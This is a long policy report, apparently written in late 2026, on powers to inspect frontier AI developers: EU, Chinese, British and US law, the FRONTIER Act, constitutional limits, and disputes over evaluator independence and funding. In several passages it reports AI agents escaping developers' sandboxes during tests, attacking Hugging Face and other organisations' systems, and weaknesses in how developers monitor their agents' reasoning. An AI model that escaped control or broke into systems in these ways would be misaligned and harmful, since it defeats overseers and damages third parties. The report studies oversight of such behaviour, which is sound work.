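Before August 2026, the Commission relied on AI developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May. Anthropic had met with the Commission four or five times but had not given it access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that most worried security experts at the time. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although no British law entitles it to such access.

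The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Some went to developers of highly advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building its own secure test environments, which it will need to evaluate models without relying on the developers' equipment.

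The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the questions went out on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), though Bloomberg dates the approach to October. Virkkunen said the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that these gave no overall picture, partly because companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

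KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) says the replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. After four months, the Commission had used its power to request information several times but had not announced any model evaluations.

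The companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover what happened. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers contested the Act's reach. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the incidents all happened during tests. But Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from sale. The Commission's case is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, than for the unreleased model that took part in the same attack. If the exemption covers unreleased models, the EU's inspectors will have to wait until a developer releases a model to inspect it, and may never inspect one kept for internal use.

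### China and Britain

China inspects earlier than the EU, but with a different aim. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could sway public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. During an inspection, the provider must explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. Officials can order corrections, and can suspend a service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious.

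A 2024 technical standard from a Chinese standards committee shows what the assessment involves. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. A pass mark of 90% would be far too low for questions about biological weapons. The measures also exclude models that are not offered to the Chinese public, so they don't cover internal use, and EU rules may not either.

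Britain has no AI statute. The AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests models under agreements that developers could decline to renew. Its early access to Mythos suggests that skill and good relations can get inspectors more access than a new law does, at least with a willing company. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but the government had announced no bill on frontier models.

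### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on developers to report on themselves. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes the same approach but allows 72 hours for incident reports and creates a supervising office within the state's financial regulator. Both laws punish false reports, but neither gives officials a right to test a model or examine a developer's systems to check those reports. If an AI agent escapes a developer's control, the state will therefore learn of it mainly from the developer, and only if the developer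 has noticed.

Two other California bills, in the form legislators considered in 2025, dealt with private inspectors. SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Under either bill, an official would have supervised the inspectors but gained no right to inspect a developer that stayed out of the scheme.

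### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The federal government has relied mainly on agreements. CQ Roll Call's Allison Mollenkamp reported in June 2026 that President Trump had signed an executive order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The White House Accord followed in September. Its six signatories promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord itself in court.

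Two bills in Congress would go further. One, proposed by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require testing by the Department of Energy before a powerful model goes on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The other, the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would rely on private inspectors instead. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that bill still in committee in early September.

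The bill would impose two kinds of inspection. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass that audit easily. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would therefore also have to hire an assessor to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A new under secretary of commerce would license the assessors. The assessments would cover internal use as well as released models.

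The assessor would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, as far as reasonably necessary. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften a report before officials saw it. The assessor would have to disclose any significant limit on its access in the report. The under secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident. The developer would have much less control than under the terms OpenAI agreed with its assessors in November, though it would still choose and pay its assessor.

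The standard that assessors would have to apply is difficult. The bill considers safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of probability and size. If *B* is the benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *H* the harm it would do, the test is roughly whether

*B* > *pH*.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $2 billion in benefits but could cause $1 trillion in harm, and the evidence is compatible with any probability of that harm from 0.01% to 1%. The expected harm is then between $100 million and $10 billion. Whether it exceeds the expected benefits depends on the probability, which no current inspection can estimate with much confidence.

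The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, sale or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the EU, the United States could therefore halt a model that its developer had never sold. An assessor who found such a risk would have to refer the matter within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean up to ten years in prison.

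In exchange, the bill would ban states from imposing new duties in the same areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, a related state law on frontier safety, as the kind of law the ban targets. One of the bill's sponsors praises this as a single national standard, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Developers would no longer face overlapping rules, but if a future under secretary licensed weak assessors, the states could not require stronger ones.

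### Powers that nobody wrote for AI

Officials can also use laws that apply to every business. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

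Deception law can also make voluntary promises partly enforceable. If a company publicly promises under the White House Accord to appoint an external auditor and never does, nobody can sue it for breaking the accord, but the FTC might argue that it deceived its customers.

California has made a similar argument. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" given how the company tested dangerous models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He claims that OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive and that its testing is a public nuisance. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer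 has found. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published. No court has ruled on the claims.

The attorney general had already served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The European Commission was still asking for this kind of count in November.

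If the case continues, the state could learn much more, because each side in a California lawsuit can demand relevant documents, question the other's staff under oath, and enter its property to inspect or test things. A judge can then order the company to change what it does. A lawsuit is the only entry in the table that offers all five powers without a private assessor in between. Courts have already made AI companies disclose sensitive records. In November 2025, for example, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times and other plaintiffs 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations for their copyright case.

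Lawsuits are still a poor substitute for inspection. They begin after something has gone wrong, they reach only evidence relevant to the claims, and a settlement can end them before the state learns much. Judges often keep trade secrets under seal, so the public may not see what the state found. The penalties can also be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. Bonta also wants court orders and the surrender of profits, which could cost OpenAI far more.

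### What the US Constitution allows

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, so an American law could not give officials unlimited access to a developer's offices and files. The Supreme Court has decided several cases about inspections, but none about AI.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts because dismantling cars was a "closely regulated" business. Warrantless inspections of such businesses are lawful if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business, if regulating it requires inspecting without a warrant, and if the statute adequately substitutes for a warrant. The statute must tell owners that inspections will happen and what they will cover, and must limit officials' discretion over the time, place and scope.

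Nearly thirty years later, in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. It held that hotels were not closely regulated, and said it had put only four industries in that class: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards. Any other business must have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, before officials can punish it for refusing an inspection.

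Frontier AI probably does not count as a closely regulated industry today, because few rules apply to it. Congress could argue that a law like the FRONTIER Act would itself make the industry closely regulated, and the danger of a catastrophe is at least as serious a reason for inspections as the trade in stolen car parts. But *Patel* suggests that the Court wants to keep the exception narrow, so a careful legislator would assume that inspectors will need warrants or subpoenas.

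Inspection would still be practical if it required a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety case, the Court held that inspectors could get a warrant without evidence of a violation at the particular business, if they showed that they had chosen it under a general plan based on neutral criteria. They could also get the warrant without telling the owner, which preserves surprise. An AI inspectorate could, for example, draw one developer at random each quarter. Under *Patel*, police may also guard a hotel's register while the hotel objects. The AI counterpart would be an order to preserve logs and checkpoints while a judge considers the developer's objection.

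Using private assessors, as the FRONTIER Act would, may not avoid these rules. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required or encouraged the tests.

Inspections could also expose trade secrets, which the US Supreme Court held to be property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that companies had sent to a federal agency. If the government promises to keep trade secrets confidential and then discloses them, it may have to pay compensation. But a company that hands over data knowing that the law allows disclosure has no such claim. A government inspecting AI developers could therefore avoid liability by keeping what inspectors learn confidential, or by stating in advance what they may publish. The second approach is less certain to work for compulsory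 inspections, because Monsanto had submitted its data in return for permission to sell pesticides, while an AI developer would get no such licence.

The First Amendment limits what a law can make a company say. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product, but in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. An AI developer could similarly challenge a requirement to publish its opinion of how dangerous its models are. A requirement to give inspectors its logs is easier to defend, especially if the inspectors publish their own conclusions.

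These decisions rule out unlimited power to inspect, but they leave room for a narrower, open-ended power. A statute could fix the purpose (catastrophic risk), the place (the systems that train and run frontier models) and the period, and still let inspectors follow up whatever they find there. The EU's rules already work roughly this way. Each request for access must state its purpose and deadline, but it doesn't have to list the tests in advance.

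### When the government is the danger

A court can check whether an inspection stays within its stated purpose, but a government may state a proper purpose while pursuing a different one. An administration that dislikes a company could inspect it every month, leak embarrassing findings, or threaten to halt its most profitable model unless the company changed what the model says about the president. The company might give in even if it expected to win in court, because a year of litigation while its rivals keep selling could ruin it.

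Governments can use ordinary investigative powers to retaliate against critics. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, finding that the agency was probably retaliating against the group for its reporting. The FTC appealed. A state can also make political control part of the inspection itself. The first risk listed in China's 2024 standard is content that violates "core socialist values". Foreign inspectors also attract suspicion. According to Bloomberg, President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could add to the tension.

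The FRONTIER Act includes limits meant to prevent abuse of its emergency orders. These orders would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, tell Congress within three days, and publish final orders. A developer could get a hearing within 30 days, with the burden of proof on the secretary, and could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. The secretary could not keep issuing provisional orders on the same facts.

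This protection has gaps. The secretary, a political appointee, could issue an order even if the under secretary, who would have most of the technical expertise, disagreed. The secretary would also decide the hearing's outcome. Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges, so a developer might have to keep a model offline for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. A president who restricted a company for some other stated reason, such as the terms of a government contract, would not be using this power.

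In the EU, by contrast, the Commission investigates, decides whether a developer has broken the AI Act and sets the fine, so an independent judge is involved only at the end. The developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and can then see the evidence mentioned in them. Outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the unredacted file if they accept confidentiality terms. The Act also gives developers procedural rights from the EU's product-safety rules (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*).

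A law could reduce the danger further by giving the power to inspect developers and the power to stop their models to different bodies. A technical inspectorate whose head the president cannot easily dismiss could inspect developers under court warrants. It would need a judge's approval to stop a model, except in an emergency, when it could stop one for a few days without approval. Inspectors could face criminal penalties for leaking secrets, as tax officials do. The law could also forbid other agencies to use what the inspectors find, for example in an unrelated tax case or contract dispute.

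These safeguards could hinder the response to an emergency. A warrant may take days, and the Hugging Face attack, which lasted two and a half days, showed that an agent that has escaped its sandbox can do a lot of harm in that time. A strict ban on sharing information might stop inspectors from warning the agency that protects power stations. An emergency exception would address both problems if the official who used it had to justify it to a judge within days. Such limits would restrain officials who expect judges to overrule them and the government to obey the ruling, but they would offer little protection against a government that ignored its courts.

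## Disputes over secrecy, independence and money

No law yet requires AI developers to hire outside evaluators, so evaluators have to bargain for access, time and the right to publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Some of that bargaining became public in the autumn of 2026.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

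In his September essay, Amodei promised that evaluators inside Anthropic could publish, without editorial control, their key findings on risks, incidents, practices and the access they did or didn't get (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). Days later OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". But on 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had been asking for significant control over publication. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said that both still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. According to one of them, Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

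Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

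Much of the original report still holds despite these replies. A company that can approve a report can also block it, and a new firm has less of a reputation to support it if it protests. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. How far such a contract restricts the evaluator depends largely on who decides what is confidential.

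The companies reasonably fear that evaluators will take trade secrets to a rival, but an outsider may need to know those secrets to judge a risk. Anthropic, for example, does not let METR see the architecture of its models. Architecture can affect how much of its reasoning a model writes down, which is why safety experts worried about the looped design of GPT-6 Astra. If Anthropic adopted a similar design, METR might have to judge how far to trust Claude's written reasoning without knowing about the change.

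Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic may redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

An evaluator may also hold back without being asked, and a rule about redactions does not help with that. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that OpenAI's feedback otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator,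 said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

### The open letter and the proposed remedies

Evaluators set out their own terms on 18 September in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people had signed it by that day and more than 200 by October, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations. The letter has five conditions:

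1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak to the company's board without a filter.
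4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

The letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The time limit would stop a company from delaying a report until people lose interest. But even the evaluators' preferred rule would let a company remove a trade secret that readers need to judge a risk, because it makes an exception for intellectual property.

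Telling readers about important redactions, a practice OpenAI accepts, places little burden on a company and lets them know that evidence is missing. But a legislator who reads that a company removed two pages on monitoring can't tell whether the pages described a clever method or a serious weakness. This is one reason to send an unredacted version to someone who can act on it, such as the board or a regulator.

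Reuters' sources described two other measures under discussion, and both could make inspections worse. One would have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Engineers are unlikely to criticise their managers in front of a colleague, and the company would learn which tests the evaluators run. The other would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but someone who has seen only one company's monitoring can't easily tell whether it is unusually bad.

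A cooling-off period, which would keep evaluators away from rivals after they leave a company, would also require more evaluators, who are already scarce. Suppose five developers each host a team of six for six months at a time. With no cooling-off period, 30 evaluators are enough. If each has to wait six months before joining another company, 60 are needed to keep all five teams fully staffed. Those waiting could analyse data or write tests, but not inside the companies, where they are most needed.

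### Employees who can speak

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Those people need to know that they won't lose their jobs for talking to an auditor.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

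Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

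OpenAI gave a different account. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that this involved a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described, but it did not say what they had done. It also denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, and said many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

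Outsiders therefore can't check either account. Both could be partly true, since a researcher may well have to disclose something sensitive to explain a fault to an evaluator in useful detail. The harm to inspection doesn't depend much on who is right. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Employees who don't know which conversation got Korbak fired may avoid all such conversations.

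OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo includes a list of approved staff, so the people on it at least know they may talk to Apollo. The list is much less help to an engineer who has noticed something wrong but isn't on it. A contract could solve part of this problem by treating embedded evaluators as colleagues under the company's confidentiality rules. Employees could then tell them about a training run without breaking those rules, and the evaluators would have their own duty to keep the information confidential.

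Employees complained about similar pressures well before anyone proposed embedded evaluation. In June 2024, 13 current and former workers with ties to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published a letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies that might be ignoring them. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that OpenAI had recently made departing staff choose between signing a promise not to criticise it and risking their vested shares. Altman said that the provision embarrassed him and that OpenAI had removed it from recent exit papers. The signatories wanted an anonymous way to alert the public and regulators. In their 2026 letter, evaluators also asked for protection against retaliation for themselves, but not for the employees who talk to them.

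### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator shows how quickly conflicts of interest arise. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture that would train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Nine months later, it chose Faculty, a part of Accenture, to evaluate its models. Each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

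A damning report by Faculty could therefore hurt sales of a product that its parent company helps sell. The open letter, published the day Anthropic announced the deal, says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Faculty may still be scrupulous, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed the conflict.

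Payment alone can also create a conflict of interest. Vals, a start-up that tests models on legal, financial and programming tasks, charges the developers whose models it tests. According to Inc. Russia, its co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to students paying to sit the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because the SAT's owner loses little if it upsets one student, while a company that tests frontier models has so few possible customers that losing any of them would hurt its business. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, prefers a comparison with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

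METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has other ties to them. It said in one evaluation report that it has access to companies' products without paying for all the computing power it uses, and that this encourages "a cordial relationship". It works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some of the people directly involved in the evaluation have close personal relationships with company employees.

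Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces funding and staffing ties across the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment", and suggests that few people would trust oil company inspectors funded by a charity that got its money from oil investors.

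METR's record gives some reason to trust it anyway, since it publicly found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support one of its conclusions. The ties that Bak-Coleman describes could bias an evaluator in either direction. Charities that donate because they fear a catastrophe might prefer alarming findings, while investors in AI companies might prefer soothing ones. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman's main point is about legitimacy, though, and a good record answers it only partly, because people who distrust METR's funders may not read its reports closely enough to be reassured.

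Barring everyone with past ties to the companies would also exclude many experts. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people who know enough to do this work will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Embedding auditors in companies creates new ties, and Chiodo expects auditors to find it hard to criticise people they drink with on Fridays.

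The funding models that people have tried or proposed each leave some dependence in place.

| Who pays | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | Anthropic and Accenture; Vals and its customers | The evaluator loses a customer if its findings are unwelcome |
| Donors | METR | Donors may have investments or strong views, and may stop giving |
| Developers, through a common fund | The proposed AI Assessment Fund | Developers may influence the fund or still choose their evaluators |
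| Government | The UK AI Security Institute | Ministers may cut the budget or press for a convenient result |

According to a proposal in Tech Policy Press for an AI Assessment Fund, philanthropy is too unpredictable and small to support the field. Siegel-Singh also wants pooled money, and Anthropic says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Pooling makes evaluators less likely to lose fees over an unfavorable report, but a company that can choose its evaluator from a list can still choose the most lenient one. To prevent this, the fund would have to assign evaluators as well as pay them.

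### Staff, money and help from AI

Andrew Freedman, who leads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Many are tiny. Vals has only 25 people, even after tripling its staff in less than a year. METR and Apollo have each embedded six people at a developer. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because a role without one cannot be audited. No team now embedded at a frontier developer comes close to meeting that standard.

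Funding is just as uneven. Vals recently raised $40 million, while Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend at least $400 million a year on their partnership. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the deepest audits would cost several million dollars a year, so $400 million would pay for dozens of them. There is therefore enough money for far more inspection than anyone does now, but much of it comes from a company under inspection, and training people to spend it well will take time.

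Evaluators also run short of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said outside teams often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

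AI can make up for part of the shortage, mainly by reading. If an AI model had picked out the most suspicious 5% of the 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face inquiry, the three researchers could have spent about two and a half minutes on each of those 3,500 items instead of a few seconds, which is enough to read most messages properly. But they would have had to trust the model about the other 66,500. If they had checked 300 of those at random and found nothing important, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 1% mattered, which could still mean up to about 665 items.

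AI tools can't examine records that a company hasn't handed over. OpenAI gave the researchers a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they pointed out gaps. The tools also make evaluators more dependent on developers, who supply the best models, sometimes at a discount, and can use stronger unreleased models themselves. AI assistance lets a small team examine much more material, but people still have to decide what to look for and whether to believe the results.

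### Self-policing and public opinion

The Trump administration would rather leave oversight to the companies. CNBC reports that the president praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he did not want to impede an industry that is driving the economy. The White House Accord doesn't specify how the outside audits it calls for should work. Ough suggests that Amodei's promise may last partly because it could deter legislation.

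Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, defended this approach by saying that a company not confident in its product's safety should not release it (ITPro, *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). A company knows its product best, and it stands to lose customers if the product does harm. However, a commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that the organisations building the models also decide what counts as passing. Huang's rule also doesn't cover harm before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents that were being tested.

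Californians seem to want more than self-policing. In a Carnegie Endowment survey from the spring of 2026, cited by Jefferson Public Radio, roughly three in four said the government should require testing of advanced AI models. The survey predates the Hugging Face attack, which probably didn't reduce support. But the rest of the country may differ, and it is easy to support testing when a survey doesn't mention what it would cost. The survey also doesn't measure how many people would change their vote over the issue, which matters more to a member of Congress.

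State politicians have gone further than the White House. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for private organisations that verify AI systems and another that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators. Abroad, nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

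### The case against compulsory inspection

Compulsory inspection could delay useful products. If a company finished a new model every two months and the law required a review of 20 business days before each release, a finished model would be waiting for about 120 of the roughly 250 working days in a year. During those days, doctors, programmers and people who repair security holes would have to use the older model, even if the new one turned out to be harmless.

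The delay would be much shorter if evaluators tested checkpoints during training and kept the full review for models that differ substantially from the previous one. Both measures require evaluators who are already inside the company. A law passed before there were enough evaluators might create a queue, and the largest developers, which have lawyers and long-standing contacts, would probably be reviewed first.

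Inspection also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit would cost up to $600,000. That is up to 1.2% of annual revenue for a developer earning $50 million, the lower threshold in the FRONTIER Act. If a deep audit cost $5 million, it would take 10% of that developer's annual revenue but only 0.1% for a company earning $5 billion. Large developers might welcome a demanding law because it would hurt their smaller rivals more.

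The bill's spending and revenue thresholds address much of this objection. Even the simpler audit would apply only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and for a company at that threshold, $600,000 is about 0.2% of a year's AI spending. These sums leave out staff time and delay, which may cost more than the auditor's fee. Thresholds could also let a smaller developer build a dangerous model without being inspected.

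Compulsion might also make inspections worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that organisations tend to do the minimum when they accept an assessment only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. He is probably right about companies that would otherwise cooperate willingly. Bauer-Kahan is more concerned about companies that test their models for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

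Kokotajlo wants the law to require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, because otherwise companies would keep setting the terms. A minimum of 20 business days, for example, would have given SecureBio five times as long with Astra.

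## Whether findings have led to restrictions

An inspection leads to an effective restriction only if someone detects a problem, judges how serious it is, decides what to restrict, and makes sure the restriction holds. If each step works 80% of the time and failures are independent, a dangerous system is restricted only about 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>).

In 2026, problems arose in detecting risks, judging their severity, deciding on release and verifying repairs. Anthropic's audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", the company wrote after its models broke into other organisations' systems. METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speed spanned the company's threshold, leaving it unclear whether the threshold had been crossed. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released it anyway. OpenAI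 says it repaired the faults that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring, but neither has verified the repairs.

### The restrictions of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic still restricted their models several times during the year.

| Restriction | Who found the problem | Who decided | What stopped | For how long | Could an outsider have forced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Reportedly Amazon researchers | US government | All customer access | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 for some users of Mythos 5 | Yes, the government did |
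| OpenAI's first training pause, July to August | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | No clear power |
| Anthropic's halted tests and training, from July | Anthropic, after first missing it | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models; riskier training environments | Several weeks, longer for some environments | No clear power |
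| Limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking features, September | OpenAI | OpenAI | General access to the most advanced features | No end date | Perhaps, for access only |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September | OpenAI | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | No clear power |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | OpenAI | Planned October release | Permanent for that version | Perhaps, for access only |
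| Anthropic's delays, November | Nobody; Anthropic reported no incident | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model; general release of some new models | At least six weeks for pre-training | No clear power over training |

The European Commission can keep a model off the European market, and the US government can limit foreigners' access through export controls. Neither power clearly lets officials stop a company from training a model.

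### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

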